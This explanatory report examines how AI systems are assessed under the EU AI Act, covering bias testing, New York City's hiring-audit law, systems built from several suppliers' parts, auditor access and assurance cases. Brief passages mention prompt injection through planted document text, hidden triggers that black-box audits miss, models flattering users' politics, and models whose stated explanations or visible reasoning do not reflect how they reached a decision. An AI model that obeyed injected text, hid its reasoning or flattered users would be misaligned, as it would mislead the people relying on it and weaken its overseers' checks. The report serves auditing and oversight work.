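Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. In 2026 the European Union extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. For Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before applying it. The provider and the competent authority must agree on a test plan, so the authority's silence does not count as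 approval. Article 60a keeps Article 60's rules on consent, oversight, incidents and liability, but not the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The omission is understandable, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. But the tests with the greatest potential for physical injury now lack one of the main protections, and national frameworks will have to replace it, for example by requiring a safety driver or a closed road.

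### When testing cannot show the required rate

Suppose the emergency-call company can find only 900 independent recordings of life-threatening calls, and the software rates all of them correctly. The ceiling on its failure rate is then 1 in 300, which is higher than the limit of 1 in 1,000. The company has not shown that the software is good enough, although it may well be.

It could narrow the permitted use, say to calls from quiet rooms. This helps when it removes the conditions that cause failures, or makes it practical to collect more cases or prove more properties. But it also reduces the number of existing tests that count. If only 600 of the 900 recordings were quiet, the ceiling for quiet calls rises to 1 in 200. The restriction also has to hold in practice. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats use outside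 the tested scope as a separate part of the risk, which is zero only if something prevents such use. A cautious assessor would count each call outside the scope as a failure. If 1% of calls were noisy and the system still handled them, those calls alone would be ten times the limit, so the software should detect noisy calls and pass them on rather than rely on a sentence in the manual.

The company could instead add a safeguard, such as a dispatcher who listens to every call the software rates as non-urgent. The rate of harm is then the software's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that the dispatcher misses. If dispatchers catch all of 29 planted errors, the ceiling on their miss rate is 1 in 10, and the combined ceiling is 1 in 3,000. Because either ceiling could be wrong, confidence in the combined figure may be as low as 90%. The planted errors also have to resemble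 real ones. A caller who sounds calm may mislead both the software and the dispatcher, and a safeguard that fails on the same calls as the software adds very little protection. Srivastava would give a safeguard credit only if tests show that it works under realistic failures. This rule is sound, but nobody has yet tested whether the method as a whole improves decisions.

Releasing in stages limits how many people a mistake can affect. A system that misses 1 in 300 life-threatening calls would, on average, miss one of the first 300. But the AI Act requires a high-risk system to comply before its first sale, so the company cannot use its first customers to gather the evidence it lacks. Staged release suits a system that has stayed within its failure limit in tests but whose provider still doubts that the test conditions were right.

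If none of this brings the ceiling below the limit, the assessor should refuse to approve the system. Under internal control the assessor is the company, which will be tempted to argue that no failures in 900 calls is good enough. This argument is defensible only if the limit may have been too strict. For example, if dispatchers working alone miss 1 life-threatening call in 100, keeping the software off the market may lead to more deaths. In that case the company should change the limit openly, record its reasons in the technical file and test against the new limit with fresh calls.

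## Testing for bias

A system can stay within its overall failure limit even when most of its failures affect one group of people. Testers need separate tests to detect this, and they first have to decide which kind of bias to look for.

Bias in the *data* means the examples used to train or test a system misrepresent the people it will be used on. A hiring tool trained on ten years of a firm's recruits learns to favour the kind of people the recruiters liked, who may not be the people who did the job well. Bias in *error rates* means the system makes mistakes more often for one group, such as by rejecting 30% of suitable women but only 20% of suitable men. Bias in *outcomes* means one group gets the job, loan or benefit less often, whether or not the system made any mistakes.

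Discrimination law is mainly about outcomes and the reasons for them. Under EU law, an employer discriminates *directly* by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It discriminates *indirectly* if a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. US law has a similar concept called *disparate impact*. Skewed data often cause the disadvantage but are not unlawful in themselves. Unequal error rates matter most when the employer has to justify the tool, because a tool that predicts poorly for one group is hard to defend as necessary.

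### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a tool recommends applicants for interview, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. 30% of group A and 15% of group B would do the job well. These shares are the groups' *base rates*. The tool recommends 80% of the suitable applicants in each group and 10% of the unsuitable ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 150 |
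| Suitable and recommended | 240 | 120 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 70 | 85 |
| All recommended | 310 (31%) | 205 (20.5%) |
| Share of those recommended who are suitable | 77% | 59% |

The tool has *equal error rates*, because it misses the same share of suitable applicants in each group and recommends the same share of unsuitable ones in each group. It does not have *equal predictive value*, because its recommendations are right 77% of the time in group A and 59% in group B. The *selection-rate ratio*, the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, is 20.5/31, or 0.66. US agencies have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

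No programmer can fix this, because the conflict is arithmetical. If *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of suitable applicants the tool finds and *f* the share of unsuitable ones it wrongly recommends, then

> predictive value = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the group with the lower base rate must have the lower predictive value. To raise group B's predictive value to 77% while still finding 120 suitable people, the tool could wrongly recommend only 35 of the 850 unsuitable people, or 4.1% instead of 10%. The two groups' error rates would then no longer be equal.

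Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in a 2017 paper on scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a related result for scores in general in 2016. If a given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, the groups cannot have equal average scores both among people who turn out to be true cases and among those who don't. Both conflicts disappear if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

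Perfect prediction would, however, make the selection-rate ratio worse. A flawless tool would recommend 300 people from group A and 150 from group B, a ratio of 0.5, compared with 0.66 for the error-prone tool. To raise the error-prone tool's ratio to 0.8 without changing anything for group A, the employer would have to recommend 43 more people from group B, at most 30 of whom could be suitable.

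### Who should choose

Each measure protects different people's interests. Suitable applicants want the same chance of being noticed whatever group they belong to, and equal error rates provide this. Recruiters want a recommendation to mean the same thing whatever the applicant's group. People who want to end a group's exclusion from a profession will look at how many people from that group get in.

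The right choice also depends on why the base rates differ. Suppose "suitable" means that managers promoted similar people in the past, and those managers routinely passed over group B. The 15% then partly reflects the bias that the test is supposed to find, and a tool with equal error rates reproduces that bias. Someone has to find out where the labels came from, because more calculations on the same data will not reveal the problem.

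In practice, the provider's engineers often decide which inequality needs a justification in a given use when they pick a metric. Legislators and courts are better placed to make that decision. They have largely done so for hiring, where courts applying discrimination law start from the outcome and then consider the employer's reasons, although EU law sets no fixed ratio. Providers of hiring tools should therefore start with selection rates and report the other two measures beside them, so that employers and authorities can see whom the choice of metric disadvantaged and how. The draft European standard on bias, which AI Standards Hub lists as covering "concepts, measures and requirements", could make such reporting routine.

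### Small groups and people who belong to several

Suppose the provider tests its tool on 3,000 applicants, of whom 120 (4%) belong to a particular ethnic minority. Even if the tool makes no errors on those 120, its true error rate for that group could be as high as about 2.5%, by the rule of three. The uncertainty is greater for the share of suitable applicants it misses, because that estimate rests on fewer people. If 36 of the 120 are suitable and the tool finds them all, it could still be missing up to about 8% of suitable applicants from that group.

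Selection rates are just as uncertain. If the tool recommends 30% of the other applicants and 28 of the 120 from the minority, the ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. In US practice, auditors also check whether chance could explain the gap. They divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, and a result of at least 1.96 is statistically significant. Here the result is about 1.6, so the auditor can neither clear the tool nor show that it has an adverse impact. With about 190 people from the minority, the same ratio would have been significant.

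Sample sizes shrink quickly when groups overlap. If half of the 120 are women and the test finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for minority women is about 5%. If 12 of those women are over 50, the upper bound for them is about 22%. Separate tests by sex, ethnicity and age can all show low error rates while the tool fails older minority women, because their results barely affect any of the three averages.

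A provider can measure error rates in small groups by recruiting extra test cases from them, then weighting the results when it calculates the overall rate. Showing that a group's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors. If the group makes up 4% of applicants, the provider would need roughly 7,500 random applicants to find that many, or it could recruit the 300 directly. Merging small groups into "other" gives a more precise estimate, but it doesn't describe any one group. If a provider cannot find enough people, it should publish the result with its wide confidence interval.

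### Proxies and missing data

Deleting race and sex from the data, as some providers do, rarely removes the bias, because other details can act as *proxies*. A postcode can indicate ethnicity, and a career break can indicate that an applicant is a mother.

Proxies can be less obvious than that. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about four million real applications to 156 employers that screened people with tools from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. The games contained no overt demographic information, and the vendor tried to remove bias from every model.

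Across all applications, the tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That ratio of 0.90 does not suggest adverse impact overall, but US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, even after correcting for the number of tests they ran. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact.

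Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps between groups, because gaps in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose the model for one job recommends 60% of White and 36% of Black applicants, and the model for another recommends 40% and 56%. If the groups are of equal size, the pooled rates are 50% and 46%. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is then 0.92, although it is 0.6 for the first job.

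Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would produce. An employer cannot detect this pattern by auditing its own tool, because it does not know what happened to its applicants at other employers.

The applications date from 2018 to 2022, and about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Such gaps are normal in this field, since applicants may decline to answer and employers may prefer not to ask. Guessing someone's ethnicity from a name or photograph introduces errors, which may differ between groups.

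### Language models that read CVs

Researchers can get around missing data by writing the applications themselves. They take a CV, change only the name or another sign of group membership, and compare the results. The method is decades old, and language models have made it easy to use.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of comparisons and names associated with women in 11.1%. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented CVs. These models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. The gaps would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Testing by sex alone would have shown the advantage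 for women but not the lower scores for Black men.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias worked in plain test prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also inferred race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, so removing names would not have been enough to hide it.

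The findings point in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to describe language models in general as biased for or against a group. The result depends on the model, the prompt and the job. A provider that builds a CV tool on someone else's model should therefore test its own product with the prompt that customers will use, and test it again when either changes. All the models in these studies are now old, so the percentages do not describe current ones.

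Tests that change only the name on a CV also cannot show whether the tool gives weight to something fewer women have, such as an unbroken career, because both versions of the CV have it. Detecting this takes data about real applicants.

### What Articles 10 and 4a require

Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also suit the people, place and setting for which the system is intended. Providers must keep track of where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what is missing. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps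 to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. If a system involves no training, as with hand-written rules, these duties apply only to the test data.

Article 10 does not specify a metric. A provider could examine its data carefully, choose equal error rates as its metric and release the tool in the example above, which has a ratio of 0.66. An employer that used the tool might have to defend it in a discrimination case.

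Providers also face a legal obstacle when they measure bias. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are easier to test for. The original Article 10 contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Union moved it to a new Article 4a, which allows such processing only if all six of these conditions hold:

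- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
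- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions protect people from having their ethnicity stored indefinitely in a vendor's files, but two of them make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to exclude outside auditors, and it is hard to reconcile with the notified body's right to full access to the data. A provider could run the auditor's program on its own computers and hand over only the totals, though the Commission should say whether that is enough. Because the data must be deleted, a provider that updates its tool a year later may have to collect sensitive data again to check whether the bias has returned.

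The amendment also extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This is useful because bias can arise after the sale. An employer may set a stricter cut-off than the provider tested, or attract different applicants. The regulation gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If a fraud model sends inspectors mostly to one district, for example, they will find more fraud there, and the next version will be trained on those cases. The recitals also mention scoring tools for public permits and licences, which may not be high-risk.

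For these additional groups, Article 4a gives permission but creates no duty. An employer can choose not to check whether its tool disadvantages Muslim applicants, unless another obligation applies, such as the impact assessment that some deployers must carry out. The article also does not require anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so a deployer that wants useful data has to persuade applicants that it will use their answers only to check the tool.

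### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated tools used for hiring or promotion in the city since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation per day.

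The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. This is a poor guide for an employer that interviews only the top tenth, because two groups can be equally likely to score above the median while one is much less likely to reach the top tenth.

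The law does not ban a tool because of its published ratio, however low. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 under its amended Human Rights Act (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group, so such an audit contains no information about the tool. In 54% of audits at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Employers may also rely on data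 pooled from several users of a tool, so an employer's published audit may contain little or no information about its own applicants.

In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always in the breakdowns by race or by race and sex together. Missing data make even the better results doubtful, since 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45% of Black applicants (90 of 200) and 50% of the most successful group, a ratio of 0.9. If another 100 applicants did not give their race and all were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be from 30% to 63%, depending on how many of them the tool selected, and the ratio could be from 0.6 to about 1.27.

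When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%, which is still far too high to say that a tool has passed. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by staff at an auditing firm, also lists data reliability and the choice of metrics among the problems with the law's tests.

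### Whether employers comply

Most employers have published no audit report or notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

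The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell which explanation applies. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

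Only nine of the 386 ratios in these reports were below 0.8. This is consistent with the later finding that 53% of audits had a low ratio, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. But the published results probably also look better than the full set would. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a reason not to post, because a low ratio can be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost more than the fine. Federal enforcement is now less of a risk because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

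Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous people. The rule keeps numbers that are mostly noise out of published audits, but readers cannot tell whether the tool treats applicants in the omitted groups well or badly.

The AI Act deals with some of these problems. It requires providers of hiring tools to register them in a central database. New York has no public register, and Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. But under the Act a provider decides for itself whether its tool is exempt, and similar discretion made the New York results hard to interpret.

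### The State Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had been "ineffective" in enforcing the law during its first two years. When auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

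The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had identified.

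Those refusals undermine much of what the department accepted. Rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, and even less often know how it scored other people, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would benefit.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among the commissioner's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The department could begin with the 17 possible violations, which it can pursue without a new complaint.

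## Assessing complex systems and parts the provider did not make

Many AI systems contain parts from several companies, and the firm that sells the finished system may be unable to look inside the most important one. Suppose a company sells local councils a system that tells residents which benefits they qualify for. It has a listed use, because public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. A search tool finds passages in the benefit rules, a general-purpose language model from another company writes an answer based on them, and a filter blocks answers that the passages do not support. The company has decided that at most 5 answers in 1,000 may be wrong. (The figures for this example are invented.)

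### Why good parts can make a bad system

Each part tested well. The search finds the right passage for 98% of questions, the model answers correctly 98% of the time when it has the right passage, and the filter catches 90% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the search fails on 20 and the model gets about 20 of the others wrong. If the filter catches 90% of those 40, only 4 wrong answers reach residents, which is within the limit.

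The sum is wrong because the filter compares each answer with the passage the search found. If the search returns last year's rule and the model repeats it, the answer matches the passage and the filter lets it through. The filter therefore catches 18 of the model's 20 errors but none of the search's errors, so 22 wrong answers reach residents. All three test results are still true, but the filter's 90% catch rate came from tests in which the search had found the right passage.

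*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that multiplying the failure rates of components gives a false sense of control, and that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. A language model's good record as an office assistant is similarly weak evidence that it will give good advice about benefits.

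Combining tools can create dangers that none of them has alone. If the benefits company adds one tool that reads residents' files and another that sends emails, neither can leak a file by itself, but the model can read a file with the first and email it with the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if it requires a capability from each. The proof does not show how often this happens, but it means that a provider cannot infer that a system is safe from the safety of its parts. Where even a rare leak is unacceptable, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) favours fixed rules that make the unsafe sequence impossible, rather than a second model that watches for it.

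Real systems fail where their parts interact. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept running and passed its health checks while its outputs got worse. Such faults took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new program for measuring text similarity, while users' questions still went through the old one. The search then returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Most of the incidents came from open-source projects, and all had either affected users or triggered an alert, so the 51% figure does not show how common such faults are in general.

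Text can change a system's behaviour as much as code can. An instruction to answer in two sentences may make the model leave out the exceptions to a rule. A document in the search collection may contain a planted sentence that the model treats as an instruction, and Paul and Nandy attribute 4% of their incidents to such text. An assessor therefore has to examine the prompt and the documents as parts of the system.

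### What the provider has to prove

The provider must show that the finished system meets the AI Act's requirements, whoever made the parts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a system is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer has duties for the model and the provider has separate duties for the system. The paper advises providers of AI agents to start by listing the system's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which suits the benefits system too. A provider is unlikely to avoid the Act's duties by selling the parts separately. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also cover interconnected AI systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

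The main evidence should be a test of the whole system as councils will receive it, with the same prompt, documents and settings. In the example, this test would find about 22 wrong answers in 1,000, so the company could not release the system. Tests of the parts would then show what to repair, since a perfect search would remove 20 of the 22 errors and a perfect model would remove only 2.

The company also needs to know what happens when a part does not work as intended. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering for finding hazards in the way controls interact. For each control, the analyst asks what would happen if it did not act, acted wrongly or acted at the wrong time. For instance, the filter might block an answer after the resident has read the first half.

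Checks between a system's parts can catch some faults while the system is in use. When Paul and Nandy deliberately broke parts of a six-component test system, such checks caught 73% of the faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but this result comes from only one test system. Assessments of whole systems are still unusual in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

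### What it can demand from suppliers

Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, mentions AI models by name but does not list what the provider may ask for. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes categories, and the right-hand column draws on them.

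| Requirement | What the benefits company must show | What it could ask suppliers for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | It has found and reduced the risks of the whole system | Risks the supplier found, what it did about them and what it tested |
| Data | Its documents and test questions suit the councils' residents | The kind of data behind the model, known gaps, results of bias tests |
| Accuracy and robustness | The rate of wrong answers with all parts working together | Average performance, conditions that make it worse, known vulnerabilities |
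| Record-keeping | It can trace how an answer came about | Whether the supplier keeps logs, and access to them if something seems wrong |

Schnurr reads the article as requiring suppliers to give only the information that the provider needs for a specific duty, and suggests that a provider may ask for more information about parts that have more influence on the system's risks. The model's developer would then have to tell the benefits company much more than the maker of its spell-checker would.

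Suppliers further up the chain are harder to reach. If the benefits company buys the model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the model's developer. The operator of a search engine that the system consults while running may not know that the search engine is part of a high-risk system. Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning that system, and have each supplier collect information from its own suppliers. This is workable, but Schnurr concedes that the article largely fails to address those earlier suppliers, so the company could find that the cloud service never obtained the information the company needs. The proposal also favours suppliers, and the series in which it appeared had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

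*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Office may also publish voluntary contract terms. Until these are available, providers should agree terms before they build on a model, while they can still choose another one.

The duty to make an agreement does not apply to people who offer the public tools or components under a free and open-source licence. If the company's search tool is open-source, its developers do not have to make an agreement with the company, but the company can read and test the code itself. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even those with an open licence. It is unclear what excluding them achieves when a company just downloads the model, because on Schnurr's reading a developer with no direct contract would have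 no duty to help.

### How a firm becomes the provider

If a council instructs a general AI office assistant to work out who qualifies for housing benefit, the council legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. It takes on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. A firm also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk.

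The original seller stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. In 2026 the European Union spelled out what this help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

None of this applies if the seller has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to the maker of a general assistant, which cannot prepare for every use, but one line in the terms of use could leave the council to meet all the duties without the seller's help. The council should read those terms before it writes the first instruction.

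The seller of a system owes the three items to a new provider, so the benefits company cannot claim them from the developer of a model it has bought. The company can ask for them in its written agreement.

### What an assessor can learn from each kind of access

The benefits company uses internal control, so a notified body's legal powers of access do not help. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a firm that uses a bought model typically has the logs, prompts, document store and records of tool use, but not the model's internals or training data. It therefore cannot show those to an auditor.

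An auditor with *black-box* access can only send questions and read the answers. This is enough to test whether changing a resident's surname changes the advice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because the results show how the actual system behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. Queries easily miss rare failures and hidden triggers. The auditor also cannot tell the model's behaviour from the filter's, so a harmless answer may mean only that the filter worked this time.

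*White-box* access lets auditors examine the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes while producing an answer. They can then calculate, rather than guess, which change to a question would push the model towards an error. They can also retrain a copy on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

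Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model can support the claim that it does not flatter users only by collecting examples in which it did not. If the auditor can also inspect the model's internal values and cannot tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics, though a better method might still find the information. Finding it would not prove flattery either, because the model may not use it. White-box access also does not show whether a search index is out of date or how council staff use the answers.

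An auditor can learn from documents and staff what the developer knew and decided. Training records may show that nobody collected data on some group, and internal test reports may show a fault that the developer never repaired. An engineer may remember why the team dropped a test. But records can be incomplete and staff can be mistaken or evasive, so the auditor should check both against the system's behaviour.

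*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, because audits differ so much. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The next requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from wider access. The idea is still useful for smaller audits, because a buyer who reads "no problems found" needs to know where the auditor was able to look.

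### Secrecy, security and possible compromises

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or a model that criminals could misuse. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. This argument is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about what a model has learned, but it does not count against access to the weights.

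Casper and colleagues describe several compromises. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. They can also write tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to that of common existing practices, and note that rivals already recruit developers' staff. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Even with remote access, an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some of the model's internal values.

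Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors on site, or having an AI system summarise it. A small benefits company is unlikely to get a large model developer to agree to either. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check the developer's confidential information and vouch for it to the provider, which seems more realistic. The developer could also give the information to a regulator, but Article 25 does not clearly provide for this, because it frames the duty as owed to the provider.

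### Explanations as evidence

Suppose the system tells a resident, "You do not qualify because your savings are above the limit." A caseworker can check this against the rules. If the limit exists and the savings exceed it, the answer is correct, however the model reached it. But the explanation does not show whether the model used the resident's surname, which someone investigating discrimination needs to know.

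Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match their actual reasoning. Tools that infer a reason by changing the input and observing the output can also misidentify the cause, and a dishonest developer can make them produce an innocent explanation for a harmful decision. The problem persists in better models because some can now control what their visible reasoning shows.

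An assessor can still use an explanation by testing it, and the test results are better evidence than the explanation itself. For example, they could take a resident whose savings are the only obstacle to qualifying and lower those savings below the limit. If the system still rejects the resident, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it now accepts the resident, savings did matter, but the surname may matter as well, so the assessor should change the surname separately.

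### Putting the evidence together in an assurance case

An *assurance case*, also called a safety case, sets out a claim about a system, the argument for it, the supporting evidence and the remaining doubts, called *defeaters*. The AI Act does not require one, but it helps an assessor see whether the test reports support the claim.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes among its types of claim those that hold only under stated constraints. The benefits company, having repaired its search, might make a claim of this kind:

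> When residents of the listed councils ask about the four benefits covered, at most 5 answers in 1,000 are wrong.

It argues that the whole system reached the required accuracy in a test, and that three further claims give reason to expect the same accuracy in use.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system is accurate enough | 2 wrong answers to 1,500 questions from caseworkers' files, a ceiling of about 4.2 in 1,000 | Residents may describe their situation less fully than caseworkers do |
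| The search uses current rules | A daily comparison with the official text | A council may publish a local change late |
| The filter blocks most unsupported answers | It caught 90% of planted errors | It cannot tell that a passage is out of date |
| The model is the one the company tested | A contract that fixes the version | The company sees only outputs and cannot check this directly |

The accuracy claim is the weakest part of the case, even though it has the most precise evidence. In the files used for testing, a caseworker has already picked out the facts that matter, but a resident may not think to mention that their partner has started work. If residents leave out a decisive fact in 1 question in 100, and the system never asks for it, that alone could cause 10 wrong answers in 1,000, twice the limit. The medical study described earlier found a similar gap between models working alone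 and people using them. Testing more questions from the same files would not help, so the company needs to test the system with residents who consent to take part.

The doubt about the model's version is easier to reduce. If the company tests 100 fresh questions every night, it will miss a new fault that affects 1 question in 200 on about 60% of nights, but it has only about a 3% chance of missing it for a whole week.

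*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats an open doubt as a sign of where the case needs more evidence or argument. The doubt does not by itself defeat the case. But the paper's worked example includes a serious doubt that neither evidence nor argument could settle. Continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. Council staff might likewise stop checking answers after a year of good ones. Somebody then has to decide whether to release the system with the doubt unresolved.

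The company has an incentive to make its case look complete, and Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can end up doing risk management for its own sake. The company should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from the release to write the column of doubts, and it should record who accepted each open doubt and why.

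## Assessing systems that act with limited human supervision

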